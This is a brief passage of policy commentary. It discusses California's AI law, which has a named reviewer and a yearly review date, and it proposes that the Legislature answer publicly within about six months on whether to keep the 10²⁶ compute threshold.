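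California comes closest to this, with a named reviewer and a yearly date, but the Legislature can ignore the reviewer's recommendation. A modest addition would require the Legislature to answer publicly within, say, six months. If lawmakers kept the 10²⁶ threshold, people could read why and check a year later whether the reasons still held.
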